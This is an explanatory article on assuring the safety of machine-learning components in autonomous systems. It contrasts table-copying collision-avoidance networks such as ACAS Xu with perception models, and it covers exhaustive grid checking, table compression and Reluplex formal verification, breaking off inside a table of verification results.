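# Safety assurance of machine learning in autonomous systems with formally defined and open-ended inputs

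## What safety assurance requires, and how the inputs change the task

Safety assurance is the branch of engineering concerned with showing that a system is acceptably safe, both before it enters service and throughout its use. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have spent decades developing ways to do this for ordinary software, which people write line by line. In machine learning, developers instead collect examples of the behaviour they want, and an algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs fit the examples. This makes the older methods harder to apply, and how much harder depends largely on the model's inputs.

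Autonomous systems (self-driving cars, drones and other machines that can operate without human control) use learned models for two different jobs. One is to replace a slow or bulky calculation whose inputs and correct outputs engineers already have. For example, a neural network can replace the large table of turning advice in an aircraft's collision-avoidance system. The other is to turn camera images or other sensor data into statements about the world, such as the position of a pedestrian. A model that does this is called a perception component. The collision-avoidance network is commonly, and correctly, said to have "well-defined inputs", unlike the pedestrian detector, but the phrase covers several properties, and a model can have some of them without the others.

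### The safety case and the 4+1 principles

A developer usually sets out the grounds for trusting a system in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a humanoid robot that might be physically the same machine in a retirement home and in a factory, but would need a different safety case in each because the hazards differ. The argument typically starts from a broad claim, for instance that a car leaves pedestrians enough room on certain roads, and breaks it into narrower claims until each one rests on something an assessor can inspect, such as a test result or a proof.

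Software standards for avionics, railways, cars and industrial equipment differ in their terms and demands. *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, by Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, identifies a common core of four principles plus one that applies across all four, hence "4+1". Their later paper, *Principled Construction of Software Safety Cases* (2013), explains how to base a software safety argument on that core.

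Under Principle 1, developers should define safety requirements that address the software's contribution to the hazards of the whole system. For example, some infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient at a set rate, had a fault called "key bounce", in which the software registered one keystroke as several, so an intended 10 mL an hour could become 100. A general requirement that the software be correct is not enough; a useful safety requirement for these pumps would specifically identify key bounce.

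Principle 2 requires that the intent of requirements be preserved as they become more detailed during design. That intent was lost in the design of an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in heavy rain in September 1993. The designers rightly wanted the spoilers and thrust reversers to stay stowed in the air. In simplified form, the software let the spoilers deploy only if there was more than 12 tons on each main landing gear or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots, and the reversers only if the weight condition was met. The aircraft touched down banked, with weight on one gear, on a runway so wet that the wheel slid instead of spinning up. The software worked exactly as specified, but because neither condition was met, the braking devices did not deploy, and two of the 70 people on board died.

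Principle 3, that the software must satisfy its requirements, is what most people mean by verification. Hawkins and colleagues cite the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, which probably crashed because software shut off the descent engines too early. Testing had not stressed the software enough with transient touchdown signals.

Software can meet every requirement and still behave in ways that no requirement covers. Principle 4 therefore requires developers to identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour, whatever its source. In 2005, a Boeing 777 flying out of Perth gave its crew false indications, and its autopilot behaved dangerously. One of its accelerometers had failed about four years earlier, and the software had correctly disregarded it, but a restart cleared the record of the fault. When the backup accelerometer also failed, the software went back to using the broken one.

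Under Principle 4+1, the required confidence, and therefore the amount of evidence, depends on the software's contribution to system risk. If the primary flight computer of a Boeing 777 fails, the crew may lose control of the aircraft with no backup, so its makers gave it triple redundancy and produced extensive evidence, including mathematical proofs. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in the UK has a computerised protection system and an independent hard-wired one. Because the hard-wired system protects against failure of the computerised one, the software needs less evidence than it would without that protection.

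Learned components affect some parts of this scheme more than others. Defining requirements for the whole system changes little, because a car that fails to brake for a pedestrian is equally dangerous whether its software was programmed or learned. The difficulty arises when those requirements are refined for individual components. A conventional team refines a requirement until a programmer can code against it. With machine learning, no programmer does this, and the training data carry the requirements instead. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network of safety engineers, points out that the data do so only implicitly, which leaves reviewers with nothing they can examine directly. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) states that a learned component has a set of training examples in place of a conventional component's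 written functional specification.

In a safety argument, however, a specification defines which outputs are acceptable for each input, and a set of examples covers only the inputs it contains. The set is closer to a sample from a specification, and the rest of that specification may not exist. Unrequested behaviour also becomes harder to find. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. No engineer designed it to do that, and inspecting the source code would not have revealed it.

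### Training, testing and generalisation

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training begins with more or less arbitrary weights. A program feeds in examples, compares each output with the desired one, measures the error, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this process, often for many passes through the whole set of examples. Nobody writes a rule for the output at any stage. The finished weights are the only record of what training achieved, and people can seldom interpret them.

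Testing uses examples that played no part in training. If a pedestrian detector errs on 2 in 100 test images, the developer can estimate that it will err on about 2% of new images, provided they resemble the test images. Good performance on unseen inputs is called generalisation. The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's error on the data used to build it and its error on the inputs it meets in use. This gap can be wide even when the training error is close to zero, because a network with enough weights can more or less memorise its examples. The Safety Critical Systems Club sees a benefit in measuring performance partly on an independent data set, because a shortcut like the snow may hold throughout the developers' own data and fail outside it.

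A network that copies a table is an exception to the rule that test data should be separate from training data. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) trained networks on a complete collision-avoidance table and tested them on the same table. This would be unacceptable for a pedestrian detector, but it makes sense here because the table already holds every grid point at which the network has to give the right answer, and the aim is to memorise them. The paper therefore describes the task as compression of a known function, with no generalisation.

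The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions under which a system or component is meant to work. A driver-assistance system's ODD might be motorways in daytime and good weather. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) distinguishes the operational domain of a whole aviation system from the ODD of the learned component inside it, and criticizes the lack of further guidance for developers on either.

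The choice of variables used to define the ODD affects how easily a system can check that it is inside it. For the same collision-avoidance use, Christensen and colleagues report that one earlier study defined the ODD as ranges of the network's own input variables, while others included weather, time of day and the pilot's reaction time. A few lines of code can check whether an input variable is within its range, but checking the weather requires a sensor. The National Academies warn that if a car relies on computer vision to decide whether it is inside its ODD, that decision will sometimes be wrong too.

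The operational profile describes how often different inputs occur in use. The University of Washington course material *Operational profiles* defines it as a probability density over the entire input space, chosen to represent the software's whole lifetime. For example, if an operational design domain (ODD) includes light rain, the profile gives the share of driving that takes place in light rain.

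### Three questions inside "well-defined input"

Calling an input "well defined" can mean that the input space (all the inputs the component could receive) has stated limits, that the correct output for every input is known, or that the frequencies of the inputs are known and stable. None of these properties guarantees another.

| Component | Does the input space have stated limits? | Does anyone know the correct output for every input? | Are the input frequencies known and stable? |
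|---|---|---|---|
| Network that copies a collision-avoidance table | Yes, named variables with ranges | Yes, at every grid point | Of little importance after a check of every grid point |
| Collision-avoidance network with no table to copy | Yes | No, though engineers can state some properties | Depends on the traffic |
| Pedestrian detector | For pixel values yes, for street scenes no | Only for labelled examples | Estimates only, which differ between places |
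| Component whose inputs change over time | Perhaps at approval; new kinds of input may fall outside | Depends on the component | No |

One part of the open-source collision-avoidance network that Christensen and colleagues used takes three inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, from 0 to 56,000 feet, and its bearing and relative heading, each from -180 to 180 degrees. Its input space is formally defined because anyone can check whether three given numbers fall within those ranges. A car's camera has an open-ended input space because nobody can list or fully describe in advance the images a car could encounter on a street. Pixel values also have ranges, but these allow any pattern of coloured dots, not only images of streets.

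Engineers can sometimes limit what an autonomous system encounters by controlling its environment. McDermid and colleagues give the example of the Docklands Light Railway in London, an autonomous system with a good safety record. Unlike a public road, the railway has physical controls that restrict human access to the tracks and a signalling system that governs the movement of trains.

The second column of the table depends on whether there is a reference function, meaning an existing table, algorithm or physical model that gives the correct output and that developers train the network to reproduce. Many practical machine-learning systems have well-defined numerical inputs but no reference function. Cofer (2023) presents what looks like an example, a collision-avoidance network that the slides suggest was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes instead of supplying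 correct answers. Cofer and two co-authors analysed the network with Marabou, a tool that checks whether a network has a stated property. They confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. They also found that, unintentionally, the aircraft did not turn away from an incoming intruder at the minimum distance. Such checks can rule out particular bad answers but, unlike a reference table, they do not give the correct answer for an arbitrary encounter.

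Numerical ranges can also admit inputs that have no right answer, even when there are only a few variables and all of them are plain measurements. The Safety Critical Systems Club gives the example of a classic data set that relates the petal sizes of irises to their species. A very wide, very short petal can pass the membership check because each measurement is within range, but no such petal occurs in nature, so it would be unreasonable to expect a species for it.

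In perception, the correct output comes from people who label images, and they are sometimes unsure which label to choose. For example, someone walking next to a bicycle could be labelled a pedestrian or a cyclist. The Safety Critical Systems Club lists this ambiguity among the ordinary sources of uncertainty in data. The model's output can be just as uncertain. In an illustration from the University of York, an algorithm gives an object in one video frame an 83% probability of being a pedestrian. In the next, almost identical frame, it gives the same object a 26% probability of being a pedestrian and a 67% probability of being a road sign.

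The frequency of each kind of input matters because a test score is an average over the mix of inputs in the test. Suppose a detector errs on 1% of common scenes and 20% of rare ones. If rare scenes make up one input in 100, its overall error is about 1.2%. If their share rises to one in ten, the error rises to 2.9%, even though the network, its ODD and the correct answers have not changed. Such a difference between the inputs in operation and those in the training and test data is called a distribution shift. The National Academies describe the problem in medicine, where a developer trains an imaging system on data from a university hospital and a hospital with a very different mix of patients then uses it.

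The network that copies a table is mostly unaffected by this. An output verified to match the table at a grid point will still match it under new traffic patterns, though the table itself could become a worse guide, which is a different failure. Perception on public roads is a harder case because new kinds of vehicles and objects will appear even inside the ODD, which is why the National Academies call such settings open worlds. These new objects expand the set of relevant inputs as well as changing how often each input occurs, and someone has to decide the correct outputs for the new ones.

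### How large the input spaces are, and why size is not the obstacle

In the model that Christensen and colleagues used, each horizontal subsystem covers 32 distances, 41 bearings and 41 relative headings, which gives 32 × 41 × 41 = 53,792 grid points. The 40 subsystems have 2,151,680 points in all. A computer running a million checks a second would check every point in a little over two seconds.

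A modestly sized colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 byte values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. There are therefore 256 to the power 150,528 possible images, or roughly 10 to the power 362,507, and no computer will ever work through them all. Nearly all of them are meaningless. Picking every byte at random would produce coloured static, however many times it was repeated.

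Perception is hard to assure because engineers lack an agreed description of the meaningful images and of the acceptable output for each. The size of the input space alone does not explain the difficulty, since ordinary software can have enormous input spaces too. A routine that adds two 64-bit numbers accepts about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs, far too many to test, but a single line of arithmetic specifies the correct output for all of them. A program that converts the same 224 by 224 image to shades of grey has exactly as many possible inputs as the pedestrian detector, and a short formula gives the correct result for each one, even if the image is static. There is no such formula for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian.

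Distances and angles vary continuously in flight, so most real encounters fall between grid points. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) explains that the table uses the nearest entry for such a point, whereas the network computes an output for any point in the space. Even if the network matches the table at every grid point, its behavior between them therefore needs a separate argument.

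Engineers hold roughly four views on what evidence suffices for components this different. One is that where a reference function exists, engineers should check every listed input against it and use mathematical proof to cover the continuous ranges in between. Advocates of learning assurance, which builds confidence in a model through planned control of its data, training and verification, hold that the same process can serve for both formally defined and open-ended inputs. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) sets out a statistical view for software in general, in which tests should be drawn from all possible scenarios of use, each weighted by its frequency. Others would follow the logic of Sizewell B and let less of the system's safety rest on the learned component, for example by adding a run-time monitor that watches the component in operation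 and triggers a safe response when it crosses a limit.

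## The case for exhaustive checking against a known function

A network trained to reproduce a reference function is a compressed copy of it, so engineers can compare the two. If the function is a table with a finite number of entries, a computer can check the network against every entry and find all copying errors before the system enters service, without anyone having to interpret the network's weights.

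The usual example is ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems intended to replace TCAS II, which large airliners carry today. ACAS Xa, for large crewed aircraft, tells pilots to climb or descend. ACAS Xu, for drones, can also advise turns.

### How ACAS X gets its table

The designers of ACAS X model an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. For turn advisories, the state in ACAS Xu has seven variables: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing and relative heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The action is one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees a second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees a second.

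Some of the ACAS X systems were not public, so *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford University, introduced two simplified open-source models. HorizontalCAS (HCAS) advises turns and VerticalCAS (VCAS) advises climbs and descents. In any given second in VCAS, each aircraft takes one of three accelerations, either an average one with a probability of 0.5 or one of two extremes with a probability of 0.25 each. The two aircraft together therefore have nine possible combinations. A reward function penalises near mid-air collisions (coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically), unnecessary alerts and reversals of earlier advice.

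A computer then gives every advisory a in every state s a score, Q(s, a). All the scores start at zero, and the computer repeatedly updates them with this rule:

Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

R is the immediate reward, T is the probability of moving to state s′, the sum runs over all next states, and γ is a discount factor that makes the calculation converge. The score of an advisory is its immediate reward plus the average of the best scores available at the next step.

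Suppose a near collision scores −1, a turn advisory carries a penalty of 0.01, and γ is 1. If flying straight has a 0.25 probability of leading to a near collision, "clear of conflict" scores −0.25. A turn that removes the danger scores −0.01, so the system advises the turn. The calculation then uses −0.01 as the value of reaching this state when scoring the advisories one second earlier, and repeats this step back through the whole encounter. The finished table holds the scores for every state, and the system picks the advisory with the highest score in its current state.

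### From gigabytes to megabytes

Julian and Kochenderfer's group solved the 36.4 million states of VCAS in a few minutes. The horizontal table for ACAS Xu itself took up hundreds of gigabytes. Its designers made it 180 times smaller by removing states where the scores vary smoothly, but the remaining 120 million states, with five scores each, still needed more than 2 GB. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) proposed replacing the table with a neural network and storing only the network's weights.

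Modern hardware can easily hold 2 GB, but certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen estimated that anything under 120 MB would fit on older aircraft computers. Their network had about 600,000 weights and took up 2.4 MB.

A network can estimate the scores closely and still give the wrong advice, because the two best advisories often have nearly equal scores. When Julian and colleagues trained a network to minimise ordinary squared error, it matched the table's turn advisories only 72–74% of the time. They then added a heavier penalty for errors that could change the ranking, such as underestimating the best advisory, and agreement rose to 90–94%. The network's advice differed from the table's in 2.02% of all states, or about 2.4 million.

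The single network also took 50 times as long as a table lookup. Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. These ran slightly faster than the table. Networks of this kind later became a standard test case for verification tools such as *Reluplex* (2017).

### Why the test can reuse the training data

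Testing on the training data is legitimate here because the data include every grid point in the table. The test checks all of these points, so there is no need to estimate performance on unseen ones.

Exhaustive checking also makes some other precautions unnecessary. Developers usually try to prevent overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones, but here they encourage it. Christensen and colleagues also trained each of their HCAS and VCAS networks five times and kept the best. In ordinary machine learning, choosing the network with the best test score would inflate the reported score, because part of its lead would be luck with that particular test. When the test covers every entry in a complete table, a score of 99.65% is the network's actual accuracy on that table, however its developers chose it.

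None of this applies between the grid points, where the network is still generalising from a sample.

### The Safety Net

With a complete list of errors, developers can also correct all of them. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) combined the networks with a small extract of the original table, which takes over wherever the networks cannot be trusted. They called the extract a safety net. Christensen and colleagues use the name Safety Net for the whole combination, and built one each for HCAS and VCAS.

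A program builds the store of corrections in a single sweep. It runs the trained network on every grid point and compares the output with the table's advisory. Where the two differ, it stores the grid point with the correct advisory. In flight, the system rounds the measured state to the nearest grid point and checks the store first. If the point is there, the system issues the stored advisory. Otherwise it uses the network's output, which the sweep has already confirmed for that point.

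The networks get 99.65% of the 2,151,680 HCAS grid points right, so the store holds corrections for the other 0.35%, or about 7,500 entries. In the table below, the stored corrections and the last row are calculated from the published grid sizes, and the other figures come from Christensen and colleagues. A MiB is 1,048,576 bytes.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Subsystems | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in each | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
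| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored corrections | about 7,500 | about 814,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the store | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain table of advisories, one byte per point | 2.05 MiB | 34.79 MiB |

The quality of the network affects only the size of the system. If the network were wrong everywhere, the store would hold the whole table, and the combination would still be correct at every grid point. The activation functions, depths and widths that Christensen and colleagues compared could therefore make the system larger, but not less safe on the grid. The system is also fast enough, since it needs one answer a second and an HCAS answer took about 20 microseconds on a workstation processor.

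With the table as the requirement, the sweep establishes whether the system satisfies Principle 3 of the 4+1 principles at every grid point. It also rules out hidden shortcuts on the grid, like the snow in the bear pictures, because the developers know what the system does at each point. The sweep should run on the software and hardware that will fly, because processors can round numbers differently, and a tiny difference could change the answer where two advisories have almost equal scores.

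### Points, boxes and the space between

Damour and colleagues wanted a guarantee that also covered the space between grid points. They divided the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring grid points, and used proof tools to work out which advisories the network could give anywhere inside each box. A box passed if the table gave each of those advisories for at least one of the box's corners. Boxes that failed, or that the tools could not settle, went into the safety net.

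This covers continuous inputs, but Damour and colleagues checked only a restricted case. They set the time to loss of vertical separation to zero and fixed the speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second, which they considered the worst case most of the time. That left 304,000 boxes, and the slower proof tools took 48 to 63 hours on the difficult ones, depending on the network. Allowing all the speeds in the table would give 121 times as many boxes, about 36.8 million. If computing time grew in proportion, the same equipment would take eight months or more, though the work could be split among many machines.

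The test is also loose in boxes where the table gives more than one advisory. In 87% of the boxes the table gives only one, so the network must match it throughout. In the others, the network can give any of the corner advisories anywhere in the box. If the table gives a strong left turn at one corner and a strong right at another, either would pass.

Christensen and colleagues, by contrast, covered every value of every variable in both open models, but only at the grid points. How much this coverage shows about inputs between the points depends on how the original table handles inputs there, and the literature disagrees. Christensen and colleagues write that the original systems interpolate, blending the scores of neighbouring entries, and that they deliberately departed from this by rounding. Julian and colleagues say the table uses the nearest entry. If Julian and colleagues are right,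 rounding reproduces the table's behaviour everywhere, and the only remaining question is whether the rounding is safe.

The grid can be fairly coarse. The bearings in HCAS are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can move the intruder by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 21,000 feet, that shifts it sideways by about 1,650 feet, more than three times the horizontal separation that defines a near mid-air collision. The system runs again a second later, which helps, but a correct answer at every grid point does not by itself ensure that two aircraft stay apart throughout an encounter. Researchers have to show that separately, and *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) reports a case in which they could not do so for an early set of networks.

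HCAS and VCAS are also much smaller than the systems they represent. HCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet a second, while the ACAS Xu standard allows speeds up to 600 knots, about 1,013 feet a second. HCAS covers distances up to 56,000 feet, and the standard requires about 85,000 for head-on traffic. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a similarly fine grid over ACAS Xu's full ranges would have about 1.2 billion states per subsystem. Checking them all would still be feasible, since a subsystem would take 20 minutes at a million checks a second. The size of the store is much less clear. Christensen and colleagues expect it to be considerably larger, and they present the sizes they report as a demonstration of the method.

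### Whether the network is worth having

Christensen and colleagues measure their savings against the 4 GiB that a table-based ACAS X needs, but their Safety Nets copy HCAS and VCAS, whose tables are far smaller. On these two models, the network saves no space. They trained the networks to give only the best advisory and not the scores, and a plain list of advisories takes very little space. At one byte per grid point, the list for HCAS takes 2.05 MiB, less than half the size of its Safety Net, and the list for VCAS is about a sixth the size of its Safety Net. Christensen and colleagues point out that their store is wasteful and that a tighter format would bring VCAS down to about 20 MiB, but packing two advisories into each byte would shrink the plain list to about 17 MiB.

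The comparison could come out differently on the full-size tables, but there is an alternative to machine learning there too. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compressed five ACAS Xu tables without machine learning. A binary decision diagram finds the output by testing one bit of the input after another, like a flow chart, and stores identical parts of the chart only once. This suits collision avoidance because neighbouring states usually have the same advisory. Each table has nearly 90 million states and takes up 944 MB. The diagrams take up between 1.8 and 2.8 MB each, about 12 MB for all five, and give the same advisory as the table in every state. Boniol and colleagues checked the final program code against every table entry.

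They also tested five of the widely used ACAS Xu networks on the same tables. The networks agreed with the tables on 92–99% of the states where the right answer was "clear of conflict", but on only 57–70% of those where the aircraft should turn. Average accuracy is a poor measure for a safety system like this because most states need no action, so a high average can hide frequent errors in the states that do. The figures may overstate the copying errors, because the networks probably learned from an earlier version of the tables. The tables that Julian and colleagues compressed had 120 million states in total, and these have about 450 million.

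The diagrams save space partly by leaving out the scores. Boniol and colleagues estimate that this alone would reduce each table to roughly 94 MB. But when there are several intruders, ACAS Xu combines the scores for each of them before choosing an advisory, which it cannot do with only a list of best advisories. The diagrams therefore handle only one intruder at a time. The Safety Nets of Christensen and colleagues have the same limitation, and both are exact copies of only part of the reference function. Julian and colleagues trained their networks on the full scores for this reason, and the need for those scores is probably the best remaining argument for using a network.

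Even so, this result complicates the case for exhaustive checking. A learned component can be checked against every entry in the table because the table is finite and known, but those same properties also make exact compression possible. Where exact compression is good enough, it removes the need for a learned component and for checking one.

### Whether the table is right

A sweep compares the network with the table, so it cannot detect a mistake that both share. Julian and colleagues found that the ACAS Xu table produced too many "split" advisories, in which the system signals clear of conflict before the threat has passed and then has to alert again. They changed the table's scores to reduce the problem. A network that perfectly copied the earlier table would have passed every check and still had the fault.

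Boniol and colleagues looked for faults more systematically by checking the tables themselves against ten properties that researchers had proposed for testing the networks, such as giving a certain kind of advice when an intruder is in a certain position. Four of the ten failed in at least one of the five tables. Verification tools had previously proved that a small number of networks satisfied several of these four. Satisfying them was an error if the table is the specification, but if the properties express what a safe system must do, the table is wrong, and so is every faithful copy. Boniol and colleagues leave open which should count as the ground truth, and someone has to decide before checking networks exhaustively against the tables can be very informative.

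The evidence that the table is good comes mostly from simulation. Engineers use an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft meet in the air, including their speeds, angles of approach and manoeuvres. They simulate many encounters drawn from it and count how often the system fails to keep the aircraft apart. In 10 million simulated encounters, Julian and colleagues measured a near-collision probability of 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ for the revised table and 1.846 × 10⁻⁴ for their first set of 45 networks. After two improvements to the training, the networks reached 1.451 × 10⁻⁴, slightly better than the table they were trained to copy. If all the encounters counted equally, that is 1,451 near collisions against 1,472, a difference too small to be good evidence that the networks are safer.

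Some of the network's departures from the table are improvements. In one simulated encounter, the network gave its warning seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided a near mid-air collision. Julian and colleagues attribute such cases to the network's smoother transitions between grid points. A Safety Net would overwrite such an improvement at any grid point, because the sweep checks only whether the network's answer matches the table's, not which is better.

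The simulated figures also depend on the encounter model. Drones over a city may meet other aircraft at different speeds and angles from those in the model. The probabilities used to calculate the scores may also be inaccurate. The probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 in VCAS are simple assumptions, and its advisories are the best only if pilots and intruders behave roughly as assumed.

Damour and colleagues reasonably argue that a manufacturer does not have to justify the ACAS Xu tables again, because they are part of an industry standard that the authorities have recognised. The manufacturer only needs to show that its copy is faithful. They still compared the hybrid system with the original table in simulation, because matching the table might not be sufficient evidence on its own. *Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy* proposes learning a better policy from scratch, with more observations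 and several aircraft at once. That policy might well give better advice, but there would be no table to check it against.

### Answers that are cheap to check

Some reference functions have no finite grid. In *A High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates* (2020), Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta consider a function that engineers can evaluate at any point but not at every point. The network that replaces it must never underestimate the true value, a requirement that might apply to an aircraft's braking distance. They shift the network's output upwards and prove that it is at or above the true value with a probability of at least 1 − ε. If ε is 0.001, the output could be too low for at most one input in a thousand. Unlike the result of a full sweep, this guarantee depends on how often each input occurs, because it assumes that inputs follow a particular probability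 distribution.

For other calculations, engineers can check each answer as it arrives. Finding the factors of 8,051 by hand is tedious, but one multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 are correct, whether they came from a mathematician, a neural network or a guess.

Answers to many optimisation problems can be checked in a similar way. Suppose a spacecraft needs at least 4 units of thrust from two engines. Engine A uses 2 units of fuel per unit of thrust, and engine B uses 3. A network outputs a plan that takes all 4 units of thrust from engine A, using 8 units of fuel. Adding up the thrust confirms that the plan meets the requirement. No plan can use less fuel, because every unit of thrust takes at least 2 units of fuel, so 4 units take at least 8. For a large class of problems, solvers can produce such a lower bound along with the answer, and comparing the two shows how far the answer could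 be from the best one.

Model predictive control, used for vehicles and industrial processes, solves an optimisation problem at every time step. The controller predicts how the system will respond to a sequence of actions over the next few seconds, looks for the best sequence that respects limits such as the edge of the road, carries out the first action, and starts again. This search can be too slow for a small onboard computer. A network trained on past solutions can speed it up by supplying a starting guess, which a conventional solver then improves. A bad guess usually makes the solver take longer, but the solver still applies the same limits to its final answer. The network can also propose the whole plan, which a simple program then runs through the controller's model once, testing every limit along the way. If the plan fails, the controller uses a fallback, such as the rest of a safe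 plan from the previous step.

In both arrangements the network itself needs little assurance, because a checker that engineers can specify and verify by ordinary methods stands between its answer and the vehicle. Developers must still show that the checker and the fallback always finish in time, since a solver that starts from a very poor guess may not. On problems with several local optima, a guess can also lead the solver to a plan that respects every limit but is much worse than the best. The check also depends on the accuracy of its model. If the model overestimates tyre grip, a plan can pass every test and still send the car off the road.

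A collision-avoidance advisory cannot be checked quickly at the moment it is issued. Whether "weak left" is the best advice depends on everything that could happen over the next minute, and confirming it would mean repeating much of the calculation that produced the table. The advisories therefore have to be checked in advance, over the whole grid.

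## The case for mathematical proof over continuous inputs

Mathematical proof can cover the states between grid points, which an exhaustive check of the grid misses, and it can work without a table. When every input is a named quantity with a stated range, engineers can write a safety property as a formula. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the range or to find an input that violates it. Testing cannot prove that the property holds, because even a billion passed tests leave infinitely many inputs untried.

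### Writing a property as a formula

Suppose a collision-avoidance network must never report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching fast. In *Reluplex*, Guy Katz and four co-authors expressed this as:

If 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v₁ ≥ 980 and v₂ ≥ 960, then "clear of conflict" does not have the best score.

Here ρ is the distance in feet, θ and ψ are the intruder's bearing and relative heading in radians, and v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the two aircraft in feet per second. A relative heading of 3.10 radians is about 178 degrees, so the aircraft are flying almost directly at each other.

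The verifier searches for a counterexample, meaning five numbers inside those ranges for which "clear of conflict" has the best score. If it finds one, the property is false and the engineers can study that case. If it proves that none exists, the property is true throughout the region.

### Two neurons by hand

A neural network consists of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the total, z. The usual function in this field is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, z). A neuron is active when z is positive and passes through unchanged, and inactive when z is negative and is replaced with zero. Everything else in such a network is linear, so verification is difficult because neurons can switch between active and inactive as the input changes.

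Katz and his co-authors use a network with one input x, two neurons a and b, and an output y:

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), y = a + b

Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1, and the task is to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The method that needs the least computation, interval bounds, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Since x lies between −1 and 1, a lies between 0 and 1. Since −x also lies between −1 and 1, b lies between 0 and 1 too. Adding the two ranges puts y between 0 and 2, which is too loose to prove the property.

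The property is still true, because y is the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1. Interval bounds ignore that both neurons depend on the same x. For y to reach 2, x would have to be 1 and −1 at once.

Splitting on the state of the first neuron recovers this information:

- If the first neuron is active, x is between 0 and 1. Then a is between 0 and 1, −x is never positive, and b is 0. So y is between 0 and 1.
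- If the first neuron is inactive, x is between −1 and 0. Then a is 0 and b is between 0 and 1. Again, y is between 0 and 1.

Every possible x falls into at least one of these cases, so y never exceeds 1, and the proof is complete.

Tighter bounds can sometimes make the split unnecessary. For x between −1 and 1, max(0, x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and max(0, −x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these two linear bounds gives y ≤ 1, because the x terms cancel. Many of the strongest current verifiers compute bounds of this kind for the whole network and split only where the bounds are still too loose.

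### How Reluplex works

The simplex method is a standard algorithm for finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities, but it cannot handle a ReLU directly. Splitting every neuron in advance would require solving a separate linear problem for each combination of states, and the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Reluplex (short for "ReLU with simplex") postpones splitting for as long as possible. It gives each neuron one variable for its total before the ReLU and another for its output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU relationship.

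Suppose the question is whether the small network can produce a y between 0.5 and 1 when x is between 0 and 1. Reluplex proceeds as follows:

1. Every variable starts at 0. This is too low for y, so the algorithm raises y to 0.5.
2. Now y no longer equals a + b, so the algorithm raises a to 0.5.
3. The first neuron has an output of 0.5 but a total of 0, which breaks the ReLU rule. The algorithm raises the total to 0.5.
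4. That total is x itself, so x must also be 0.5, and the second neuron's total must be −0.5.
5. The second neuron's output should therefore be 0, which it already is. Every constraint now holds, and x = 0.5 is the answer.

This search needed no splits. In a larger network, one repair can keep undoing another, so Reluplex splits on a neuron after trying to repair it five times. It also keeps narrowing the ranges of the variables, and once a neuron's total can only be positive, or only negative, its state is known and it needs no split. Katz and his co-authors found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons often settled the state of all the others. When a case ends in a contradiction, the algorithm traces which split caused it. If it was the fifth of eight nested splits, the algorithm can undo the three later ones immediately.

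### The ACAS Xu study

Katz and his co-authors applied the method to the 45 early ACAS Xu networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons. In these networks the lowest score is the best, unlike in the tables described earlier. The table below gives the ten properties and the results from *Reluplex*. The times are converted to hours and added up over all the networks that the tool finished.

| Property | Result | Time |
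|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 | 7.8 hours |
| 4. Intruder close ahead, flying the same way but slower: never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 | 3.5 hours |
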